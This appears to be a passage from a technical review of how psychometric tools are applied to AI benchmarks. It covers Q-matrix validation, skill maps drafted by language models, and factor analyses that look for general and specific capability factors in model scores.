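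Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, developed a test that needs less computation. It compares two standard estimates of the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, which agree in large samples only if the model is right, so a discrepancy signals an error. They started from the answers of 536 pupils to 15 fraction problems with five skills, simulated samples of 134 pupils, and deleted whole skills from the map. They judged that removing skills 2 and 4, which mattered mainly for the hardest items, distorted the map more than removing skills 1, 3 and 4. They report good power under realistic conditions. A test like this can detect that a skill is missing from the map, which modification indices cannot do because they only cover skills that already have a column. But it doesn't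 identify the missing skill or the items that need it.

None of these methods can detect several kinds of error. Swapping the names of skills doesn't change any probability, and neither does using a label like the "A" above for what is actually A and B together. If two profiles fall into one equivalence class, the answers can't reveal that the wrong one was chosen. According to the German research funder DFG's description of a project on model fit, studies have checked the accuracy of map-validation methods only for selected types of error.

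Every accuracy figure in these simulations measures agreement with a skill profile and a map that the researchers wrote themselves. A program assigned which skills each test-taker had or lacked, and all test-takers solved a given item in the same way. Real test-takers may have only part of a skill, or may reach the same answer in different ways. For example, one AI model might recall a formula that another derives. In that case there is no single true map for an analyst to recover, and the simulations can't show how often that happens. The dissertation on diagnosis models reports real data from 2,032 pupils who took a new primary-school mathematics test designed around predefined skill maps. Most of the diagnosis models fitted the data unacceptably, and the pupils' skill profiles predicted their mathematics grades hardly any better than a single ability score did alone.

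## Skill taxonomies made by language models and how they are checked

Unlike the simulated tests, a real benchmark has no true skill map to check against, and it may contain thousands of questions, too many for specialists to tag by hand. Several groups have therefore had a language model read the questions and list the skills. The result resembles an expert's map, with readable names and entries for every item, but deciding what would count as evidence that it is right takes some care.

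### From question text to skill profile

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a map in *SKILLEVAL* for 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), BBH (reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (puzzles set in stories) and IFEval (instructions about form, such as a word limit). They had results from 3,811 language models on every item. Their method, SkillEval, has four steps.

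1. **Labelling.** GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads each question and lists two to four skills. The prompt asks for phrases that join a mental process to a subject, such as applying Gauss's law to cylindrical charges. It forbids broad labels like "logical reasoning" and any label that would fit more than 15% of a benchmark's items. This step produced 13,276 different phrases, with an average of 2.9 per item.
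2. **Embedding.** A second network turns each phrase into a list of 768 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Clustering.** A program starts with each phrase in its own group and keeps merging the two groups whose phrases are most alike on average, until 100 groups remain. Each group counts as one skill, and an item requires a skill if any of its phrases ended up in that group. Since an item's phrases often fall into the same group, the average item has only 1.5 skills in the finished map.
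4. **Fitting.** A neural cognitive diagnosis model estimates each language model's level on the 100 skills from its right and wrong answers.

The fitted model predicts that language model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly with probability

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Big(f\big(a_j(\boldsymbol{\theta}_i-\mathbf{d}_j)\odot\mathbf{q}_j\big)\Big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ lists the language model's 100 skill levels, each between 0 and 1. For each item, $\mathbf{d}_j$ lists its difficulty on each skill, $a_j$ is its discrimination, and $\mathbf{q}_j$ is its row of the skill map. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so multiplying by $\mathbf{q}_j$ sets to zero every skill that the map doesn't list for the item. The function $f$ is a small neural network, and $\sigma$ is the usual S-shaped curve.

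Suppose an item has a discrimination of 0.8 and two listed skills, with difficulties of 0.5 and 0.6. For a language model with levels of 0.9 and 0.4 in those skills, the inputs to $f$ are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16, plus 98 zeros for the unlisted skills. If the model's second level rose to 0.7, the second input would rise to 0.08.

Raising any number in $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ can never lower the predicted chance of success, because the program replaces every negative weight in $f$ with zero. Each layer of the network then passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a curve that never falls, so a larger input can't reduce any later output. Without this constraint, the network could fit the data by treating a high number as a sign of weakness, and nobody could read $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ as a list of masteries. The constraint sets which end of each scale means greater mastery,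 but it doesn't help show that the items on a scale share a skill.

Within this limit, $f$ can learn how skills combine, whereas DINA assumes that every listed skill is necessary. Arda and colleagues illustrate this with two items. On a BBH puzzle about people trading books, language models with both listed skills succeeded 74% of the time, and those with only one succeeded 33% or 22%, depending on which. On an IFEval item, the listed skills were keeping to a word count and adapting dialogue in Urdu. Models succeeded 97% of the time with the word-count skill alone, 42% with the Urdu skill alone and 93% with both. Arda and colleagues conclude that either skill is enough. But models with both skills did no better than those with the word-count skill alone, so the Urdu label may be superfluous.

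### Checking the labels

In one check, a language model rated the names of the skills about as clear as the Common Core standards for American school mathematics (4.07 against 4.14). Clear names can still be attached to the wrong questions, so three annotators with master's degrees in engineering looked at 780 pairs of a skill and a question and judged whether answering the question required the skill. A majority said yes for 652 pairs (83.6%). The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.715, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

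This supports the labels fairly well, but one in six of the sampled assignments was rejected. At that rate, more than 2,000 of the about 13,900 assignments in the finished map would be wrong. The rate across the whole map may differ, because the sample took at most ten questions per skill, so a skill with ten questions counted as much as one with 1,880.

The annotators also saw only the skills that the map had assigned, so the check does not test whether needed skills are missing, as Arda and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier simulations, omitted skills were particularly harmful. The labelling prompt causes some omissions by design, because it bans general labels. A broad ability, such as keeping track of a long problem, therefore has no column in the map, and if many questions depend on it, its effect shows up in the estimates of the named skills.

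*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) used a stricter check for 50 tasks labelled by Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Two annotators chose each task's core skills from a shuffled list of the model's labels and plausible labels from other tasks in the same domain, without knowing which were which. Of the labels that both chose, 97.7% were the model's. When asked about coverage, both judged it at least mostly complete for 49 of the 50 tasks. Including labels from other tasks makes it harder for annotators to approve the model's labels out of politeness, and the coverage question addresses omissions, although "mostly complete" still allows for some.

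In another experiment, Arda and colleagues had 2,470 mathematics and science questions labelled with and without a reference solution. The words shared by the two sets of labels made up 37% of all the words in either set, compared with 73% for two runs that both used the question alone. Some of the difference may be rewording that clustering would remove, but the solution clearly changed which skills the labeller named.

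Another language model compared the labels made from the question alone with those made using the solution, for 600 questions and in both orders of presentation. It preferred the same set in both orders for only 357 questions, and chose the solution-aware labels in 49.6% of those. It tended to prefer question-only labels in mathematics and solution-aware labels in science. The nearly even split doesn't show that the two sets are equally accurate, since a judge that can't identify the needed skills would produce the same result. The final map uses question-only labels, partly because many benchmarks have no reference solutions.

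There is also no obvious standard for judging the clusters. The silhouette score compares how close each phrase is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. With 50 skills, the chosen clustering method scored only 0.053, while a rival scored 0.144. Yet the chosen method gave the best predictions at every number of skills tried, so a higher silhouette score did not mean better predictions. Prediction quality also did little to settle the number of skills, because AUC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721 from 50 to 500 skills. Arda and colleagues chose 100 as a compromise between readability and performance.

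A group's short name may not describe all of its items. The group called "Quadratic Formula" has 451 items, including one that asks for which $x$ the expression $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$ exists. The answer follows from $x^2\ge 25$, which can be solved without the quadratic formula. The annotators worked from revised, more descriptive names, so their approval doesn't necessarily apply to the short ones.

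### Stable profiles and fixed maps

Skill profiles are of little use if they change whenever someone refits the model. Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different random starting points. For each skill, they correlated the 3,811 estimated levels between runs, and the average correlation was 0.96. For IRTNet, a neural form of multidimensional IRT whose 232 to 1,024 dimensions have no names and no skill map, the correlations averaged about zero.

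Much of that contrast is expected, because an unrestricted model's axes can rotate freely. Arda and colleagues therefore also found the rotation that best aligned each pair of IRTNet runs. The correlations rose to 0.43 with 232 dimensions but only to 0.10 with 1,024, so rotation was not the only problem. SkillEval's profiles are much more reproducible.

A wrong map would also give reproducible profiles, as long as it stayed fixed. In the invented table from the beginning, suppose someone labels items 1 and 3 "arithmetic" and items 2 and 4 "chemistry". Each label then covers one arithmetic question and one chemistry question. The share of right answers under each label is as follows.

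| | "Arithmetic" (items 1 and 3) | "Chemistry" (items 2 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% |
| Model C | 100% | 50% |

These shares come out the same every time an analyst recomputes them, but they hide the difference between A and B. Similarly, each retraining in SkillEval uses the same answers and the same assignment of items to columns, so each column ends up summarizing the same group of items, whether or not those items share a skill. The 0.96 therefore shows that the map removes the freedom to rotate, not that the map is correct.

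A harder test would repeat the labelling as well as the training. Arda and colleagues leave a joint test of the prompt, the embedding and the clustering to future work. There is some reason to expect its results to be less stable. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) cites work by Kim (2026) in which the same language model wrote a map repeatedly at the same settings. The mastery profiles of many test-takers changed from one map to the next, and a majority vote across the maps did not fix this.

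### Letting the answers revise the map

SkillEval never changes its map in response to the models' answers. In the study of competition mathematics mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues instead treat the map drawn from text as a first guess, or prior, that the answers can override.

They embed each problem with its worked solution, group similar texts into 28 clusters, and have Google's Gemini 3 Pro describe the skill behind each cluster. They check each description against its cluster's most distinctive keywords. Each problem belongs to one cluster, so the draft map lists one skill per problem, and any second skill has to come from the answers.

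A number $p^*$ expresses confidence in the draft. If the draft lists skill $k$ for item $j$, the prior probability $r_{jk}$ that the item needs it is $p^*$, and otherwise it is $1-p^*$. The evidence from the answers then shifts the odds:

$$\log\frac{P(q_{jk}=1)}{P(q_{jk}=0)}=\sum_i\big[\ell_{ij}(1)-\ell_{ij}(0)\big]+\log\frac{r_{jk}}{1-r_{jk}}$$

The term $\ell_{ij}(1)$ is the log-probability under DINA of model $i$'s actual answer if the item needs the skill, and $\ell_{ij}(0)$ is the same quantity if it doesn't. The program cycles through drawing each model's masteries, drawing each entry of the map from these odds, and updating the slip and guess rates. Because it handles one entry at a time, it doesn't have to list every possible profile.

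Liu and colleagues set $p^*$ to 0.9. For a skill missing from the draft, the last term is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so the answers must favour adding the skill by more than nine to one. Spread over the study's 2,765 models, this is less than 0.001 per model, so a tiny but consistent improvement in fit is enough. The sum also treats the models as independent, although the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which includes many variants of a few base models. The answers may therefore outweigh the draft more easily than they should.

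The method worked very well in simulations. Liu and colleagues generated answers from known maps with 15 or 30 skills, made each draft by redrawing a tenth of the map's entries by coin flip, and fitted the result. With 15 skills and sharp items, they recovered the map and the profiles almost perfectly. The table shows the hardest case, with 30 skills and success rates of 70% for models with the needed skills and 30% for the others, again with $p^*$ at 0.9.

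| Items | Models | Items with every skill correctly listed | Single skills correctly classified | Whole profiles correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 96.6% | 98.0% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 61.0% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 97.1% | 99.8% | 93.3% |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% |

The map of items to skills improved with more models, while more items made the models' skill profiles more accurate. Lowering $p^*$ to 0.6, with 500 models and 1,000 items, reduced the share of items with every skill correctly listed to 86.0%, so a confident prior helps when there are few models and the draft is mostly right. As in most such simulations, the draft's errors were random, half of the items required only one skill, and the simulated results followed DINA's rule by construction.

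In the real data, models credited with every skill an item needed still failed it about half the time on average. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, which the models solved only 26% of the time overall. But an omitted skill would also produce a high slip rate, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues also cite a theorem that such estimates become exact as data accumulate. It requires every possible skill profile to occur among the test-takers, which is infeasible with 28 skills. The simulations succeeded without meeting that condition, so it isn't strictly necessary, but the theorem gives no guarantee for this dataset.

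Comparing the draft with the revised map for 45 selected problems, Liu and colleagues describe three patterns.

- **Agreement.** For the sum $i^5+i^{-25}+i^{45}$, both maps list complex numbers and nothing else.
- **Augmentation.** For the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola, the draft lists the range of functions, and the revision adds solving equations, which the solution does involve.
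- **Reclassification.** One problem asks when two quadratic equations share a root. The draft lists complex numbers, probably because $r^3=1$ appears in the solution. The revision replaces this with solving equations and the range of functions.

These examples are persuasive, but others in the same appendix are not. The revision adds "Game Theory with Integers" to a problem about summing the odd integers between 500 and 700, an addition that Liu and colleagues call noise. It adds five skills, including word problems with percentages, to a problem about the remainder of a polynomial division, but in their comment they defend only the solving of equations. It also adds "Circles and Angles" to a problem about applying a function 2,005 times. They justify this by a deep link between the function and the doubling of angles, although the printed solution uses only counting.

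The program revised the map using only right and wrong answers, without the mathematics in the problems. It adds a skill to an item whenever models that have the skill do better on that item. Because strong models tend to have most skills, an added skill may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than a step in solving it. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) similarly notes that, on school tests, an algorithm can improve a map's fit without being able to explain the misconception behind an error.

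Liu and colleagues also report that ranking models by average mastery across the 28 skills gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and they take this as support for the estimates. The comparison is a useful check for gross mistakes, but both rankings come from the same answers, and an average over skills can't show that the individual skills are right.

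### Maps made by experts

For comparison, Kuang and colleagues used human experts for the financial benchmark described earlier. The three annotators were an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor. The concepts came from the outline of China's accountancy examination, and each annotator wrote one question per concept. The other two checked and tagged it, and all three discussed any disagreement. Agreement on the link between questions and concepts reached 0.937 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 again means perfect agreement.

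That is much higher than the 0.71 among SkillEval's annotators, but it is easier to agree on what a question is about if its author wrote it to test a single concept. SkillEval labels questions that other people wrote for other purposes, which is the usual situation with AI benchmarks.

Fan, Bialo and Li (2026), in *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, compared how well people and AI models map test questions to the skills they require. They used an existing reading comprehension test with 20 questions, for which an earlier team had built a map of five skills from students thinking aloud, expert judgment and real answers. Four doctoral students and several AI models received the same training materials. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's map agreed with the validated map at a kappa of 0.63, higher than all four people, while the other models ranged from 0.12 to 0.33. In January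 2026, newer versions did worse. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.42, below all four people. Each model produced only one map, so some of the change may be due to chance.

ChatGPT 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.97) but poorly with the validated map (0.24 and 0.26, respectively). A second language model is therefore a weak check on the first, because both can make the same errors.

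The newer ChatGPT 5.2 listed no vocabulary or grammar skills for any question, on the grounds that no item depended on rare words or complex sentences. Fan and colleagues treat this as a departure from the coding rules, and for students learning English they are right. For a test of language models, leaving these skills out might be better, because a skill that every test-taker has can't explain who succeeds. Most expert skill maps describe what people need, so they may not suit language models.

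School arithmetic is easier to map. Zhang and colleagues had four language models map 11 fraction problems to four skills, 100 times under each of several settings. When asked directly for a map, the models matched the experts' map on 87.7% of entries. But maps that agreed with the experts' map to a similar degree differed in how well they fitted the answers of 536 pupils, so agreement with experts is not enough to show which map describes the pupils best. Tamboli and colleagues cite a 26-question thermodynamics test on which a map drafted by a language model fitted about 600 students' responses better than the experts' map did. Experts know how people go wrong, but their map, like a model's, is a hypothesis to be tested against students' answers.

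### What a question's wording can't show

Even for fractions, the skills needed depend on the method. For one of the problems, $4\tfrac{4}{12}-2\tfrac{7}{12}$, the experts assumed in their map that a pupil separates the whole numbers from the fractions and borrows from the 4, because 4/12 is smaller than 7/12. A pupil who turns everything into twelfths gets 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12, or $1\tfrac{3}{4}$, without borrowing. Annotators who all had the first method in mind would agree, wrongly for this pupil, that the problem requires borrowing.

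Agreement among annotators shows that people who read a question see the same skill in it. A language model acting as judge can show that a label is clear and plausible, and an embedding can show that two labels or two questions have similar wording. These checks assess only text, but whether a given AI model needs the skill depends on how it answers. It may instead have memorized the solution or eliminate implausible options.

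Zhang and colleagues also asked language models to solve each problem in steps and label every step with a skill, to get closer to how the models solve the problems. The map rebuilt from those labels agreed with the experts on 80.9% of entries, less than the directly requested maps did, and varied more between runs. But the steps made disagreements easier to examine. For example, GPT-4o mini sometimes borrowed correctly but labelled the step as simplification. It also labelled all four required skills on eight of ten test problems but solved only five, so it could name the right operations without carrying them out correctly. Zhang and colleagues treat the written steps as claims to check, because earlier research found that a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

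*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a label that described the questions' topic but missed what drove the scores. The method has a language model describe the capability behind each question, clusters the descriptions, and repeatedly splits the clusters to form a tree that runs from broad capabilities to single questions. A statistical test then finds branches where a model does badly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on a branch about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the questions in that branch turned out to be toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

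Zeng and colleagues also tested their labels in two ways that go beyond human approval. On withheld questions, models did worse in the weak areas found by EvalTree than in those found by two rival methods. The researchers also generated results for a hypothetical model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree generally recovered those weaknesses better than its rivals. In both tests, however, a language model decided which questions belonged to each weakness, so a misreading of the questions could affect both the labels and the tests.

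Their training experiment depends less on such judgments. A language model wrote two sets of practice problems, one aimed at the weaknesses found in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and one at mathematics in general. Training on the targeted problems improved accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the general ones, so the descriptions were useful for choosing what to practise. But the gain was in accuracy on the whole test set, and a better mix of topics could produce it even if the branches did not correspond to separate skills. To test a single entry in a skill map, one would train a model on that skill and check whether its items improve more than the others.

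## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

Factor analysis does not need skill labels because it infers factors from the scores. Researchers who have applied it to AI models have reported one, three, five and eight factors. They studied different models and tests, and they also counted factors by different rules and used "variance explained" for different quantities.

### Variance explained and the number of factors

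Suppose that a group of models has taken $p$ tests, and that an analyst rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. The total variance is then $p$. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The first component uses the weights that capture as much of the total variance as possible, and the amount it captures is its eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. If every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the total is

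$$\frac{\lambda_1}{p}=\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}$$

Twelve tests that all correlate 0.73 with one another would give 9.03/12, or 75%.

A principal component mixes what the tests share with what is specific to each one, such as an unusual answer format. Factor analysis separates the two. When the factors are uncorrelated, a factor's share of the total variance is the average of its squared loadings, so a factor with a loading of 0.8 on every test explains 64%. Some authors instead report a factor's share of the shared variance, which is a larger number. If all the factors together explain 80% of the total variance, a factor that explains 72% of the shared variance explains about 58% of the total.

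The simplest rule for choosing the number of factors is Kaiser's, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Such a component captures more variance than a single test has. The rule keeps too many components when there are few models, because unrelated tests then correlate by chance. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue would usually be above 3, and the rule would keep about 18 components. Parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many random tables of the same size as the real one and keeping only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables.

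Fit indices measure how well a fitted factor model reproduces the correlations in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which all tests are unrelated, and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) does the same with a penalty for complexity. Higher is better for both. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity, so lower is better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) follows conventions that treat a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10 as acceptable, and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.06 as excellent.

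### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language tests. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Mathematics problems, for example, loaded highly on reasoning, and tests of predicting text loaded highly on language modeling. According to Kearns, comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling.

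The three-factor model fit the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Kearns notes that Burnell and colleagues expected this from such a small sample. With only 29 models, chance can easily change which tasks group together, so the result is stronger evidence for some common structure in the scores than for exactly three abilities. Burnell and colleagues also warned that adding other kinds of tasks might change the factors.

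Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, knowledge of particular subjects, and reading. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

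The four expected abilities did not appear, and a model that assumed them gave negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.814, and a two-factor model reached only 0.870. Ilić and Gignac then used a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower one. The general factor explained 65.6% of the total variance, and a weaker second factor covered knowledge and reading. To get an acceptable fit, they also had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained, including the European and American history tests.

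Their result is therefore a strong general factor with further structure underneath it. Metabench, a 2024 project that selected a small, informative subset of the items in six benchmarks, also found one common factor behind the scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor that left some correlations unexplained. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were more closely related than the general factor explained, probably because MMLU includes mathematics and science questions.

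### Eight factors, or one

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarization, legal and medical questions, and dialogue. They reported eight factors, which they named with help from two language models, based on the tasks with the highest loadings. The names include "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Some factors combined tasks on different subjects. For example, symbolic arithmetic and a summarization task shared a factor, which the researchers named "precision and fidelity" because both tasks require exact output.

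Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance. Both rules tend to keep many factors, and with only 60 models, the weaker ones may be accidents of the sample. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They also keep the factors uncorrelated and prefer rotations in which each task loads on few factors. Such a rotation tends to spread any general factor across the named skills, just as rotating the axes earlier replaced "overall strength" with arithmetic and chemistry.

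*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports the opposite result for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper used benchmarks that people commonly use to judge a model's general intelligence, and this choice may have made a common factor more likely.

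*AI Cartography* analyzed answers to individual items from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. It compared six structures, including unrelated factors for each benchmark, a single general factor, and several combinations of general and specific factors. To limit overfitting, the team repeatedly sampled items, fitted each structure, and checked its predictions on withheld answers. The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA, at 0.04, but an AUC of only 0.77 on the withheld answers. The team preferred a bifactor model, with a general factor and an uncorrelated factor for each benchmark, which had a slightly worse RMSEA of 0.05 but an AUC of 0.95. A single general factor had an RMSEA of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.90.

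Even the best structures left some pairs of items more closely related than the factors could explain. When the team shuffled the assignment of items to benchmarks and refitted the factor models, the flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a benchmark's name identifies a separate ability. Ranking AI models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average changed which ones came out on top. Only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%.

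The strength of the general factor may also change over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared scores on four tests across different periods. The first principal component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that models trained to reason at length introduced a second dimension. This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. Their scores can contain at most three components, and replacing a single model could change the result completely.

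### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the one-factor idea to place models on a common scale. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though few models have taken all of them. The method resembles two-parameter IRT, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

$$\text{expected score}_{mb}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

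Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If two models have no benchmark in common, the index can still compare them through other models that were tested on both sets of benchmarks. The index can therefore cover years in which old benchmarks became too easy and new ones replaced them.

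The formula assumes a single dimension, so the index itself is not evidence for one. The evidence comes from correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of this correlation comes from the span of time covered. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations even between benchmarks that rank current models differently.

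Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explained about half of the variance. Parallel analysis gave a borderline result on whether the second component exceeded chance. Models scored high on the second component if, for their general level, they were good at working through tasks with software tools and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened the first component because filled-in scores tend to follow a model's overall level.

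A single scale works badly for comparing people with AI models. Most people find certain visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse, and one number per test-taker can't represent both patterns. One proposal therefore extends the index to four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work with tools, and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits gave different abilities. The fits agreed on these four only after the analysts added assumptions, for example that a new release in a model family usually improves on the previous one.

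### Model scale as an explanation

Larger models, trained on more text with more computation, do better on most tests. This alone could produce a general factor. Suppose that scores on two tasks each correlate 0.8 with scale and otherwise have nothing in common:

$$x_1=0.8\,s+0.6\,u_1,\qquad x_2=0.8\,s+0.6\,u_2$$

Here $s$ is scale, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unrelated influences on each task, all with a variance of 1. The tasks then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. An analyst who saw only the scores would find a strong common factor, and that factor would be scale. The partial correlation shows how closely the tasks are related once scale is held constant:

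$$r_{12\cdot s}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1s}r_{2s}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1s}^2)(1-r_{2s}^2)}}=\frac{0.64-0.64}{0.36}=0$$

If the two tasks had instead correlated 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.31, and scale would not be the whole explanation.

In several studies, the general factor increased with model size. Burnell and colleagues' broad comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. Ilić and Gignac's general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the parameter count itself. In *AI Cartography*, the general factor rose steadily with size, whereas most benchmark-specific factors barely changed. The factor for the instruction-following benchmark IFEval depended on how developers had tuned the model and hardly at all on its size.

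Kearns tested whether model size explains the correlations between tasks, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from the reasoning benchmark BBH. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, with a floor at the score expected from guessing. Kearns then subtracted the predicted score from the actual score to get the part that size does not explain. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for these differences.

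Model size explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores on the task it predicted best and only 12% on the task it predicted worst. Even if it had explained 52% on every task, size alone would have produced correlations between tasks of only about 0.52. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining correlation could therefore still come from scale in a broader sense.

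Kearns then compared four factor models, each with five factors. Two of them used the original scores and two used transformed scores. In each pair, one let parameter count influence the factors and the other left it out. The transformation reverses the S-shaped curve, so that equal steps in ability become equal steps in score:

$$B'=\log\frac{B-c}{1-B}$$

In this simplified form, $B$ is the share of right answers and $c$ is the guessing rate. On a task with two options, scores of 75%, 95% and 99% become 0, 2.2 and 3.9. The four points between 95% and 99% therefore count for almost as much as the 20 points between 75% and 95%.

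| Scores | Parameter count in the model | Largest factors' shares of the shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first row is a proxy for model size and disappears once the analysis accounts for size. But the factor also disappears in the second row, which uses no information about size. The transformation alone produces nearly the same split, so this comparison doesn't show that controlling for size removed the factor. The drop in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence for the influence of size.

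Nor do the new factors separate ability from scale. All three large ones still increase with parameter count. The first rises among fairly small models and involves simple tasks such as counting objects. The third rises mainly among the largest models and involves tasks with many steps. They may be different skills, but they could also partly reflect differences in difficulty. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate with each other, so a general influence may have moved into those correlations instead of vanishing. (In a separate test on withheld tasks, the full model's predictions were somewhat better than those from principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.)

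A general factor that came entirely from scale would still describe a real difference between models. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, age would explain much of the correlation between reading and arithmetic. Older pupils would still be better at both, and an overall score would help predict a pupil's performance in a third subject. But it would be a mistake to treat that score as a talent separate from age, or to expect it to distinguish equally well among pupils of the same age. Similarly, a factor estimated from models ranging from one billion to 100 billion parameters may be of little use for judging which of two leading models is better at a particular job.

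### The effects of models, tests and averages

The headline percentages measure different things and come from very different samples.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors, the largest with 33% | Shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor with 65.6%, plus a narrower factor | Total variance |
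| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eight factors that together pass an 85% threshold | Cumulative variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% | Total variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | First component with about 50%, second borderline | Total variance, including what is specific to each test |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 72% and 16%, or 41%, 37% and 14% after transformation | Shared variance |

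The larger samples come mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which includes many related models. Standard factor analysis treats each entry as an independent test-taker, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In a random table of 19 unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.1 with 4,395 independent models and about 1.6 with 200. If the 4,395 entries carried only as much information as 200 unrelated models, parallel analysis could accept a factor with an eigenvalue of 1.3 that it should reject. Popular model families also have more influence on which tests appear to correlate.

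Ilić and Gignac checked this by repeating their analysis with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, using a stricter definition of a duplicate each time. The results were very similar, so near-copies probably did not create their general factor. But their strictest filter relied on similar names and equal parameter counts, and models with the same base can have very different names.

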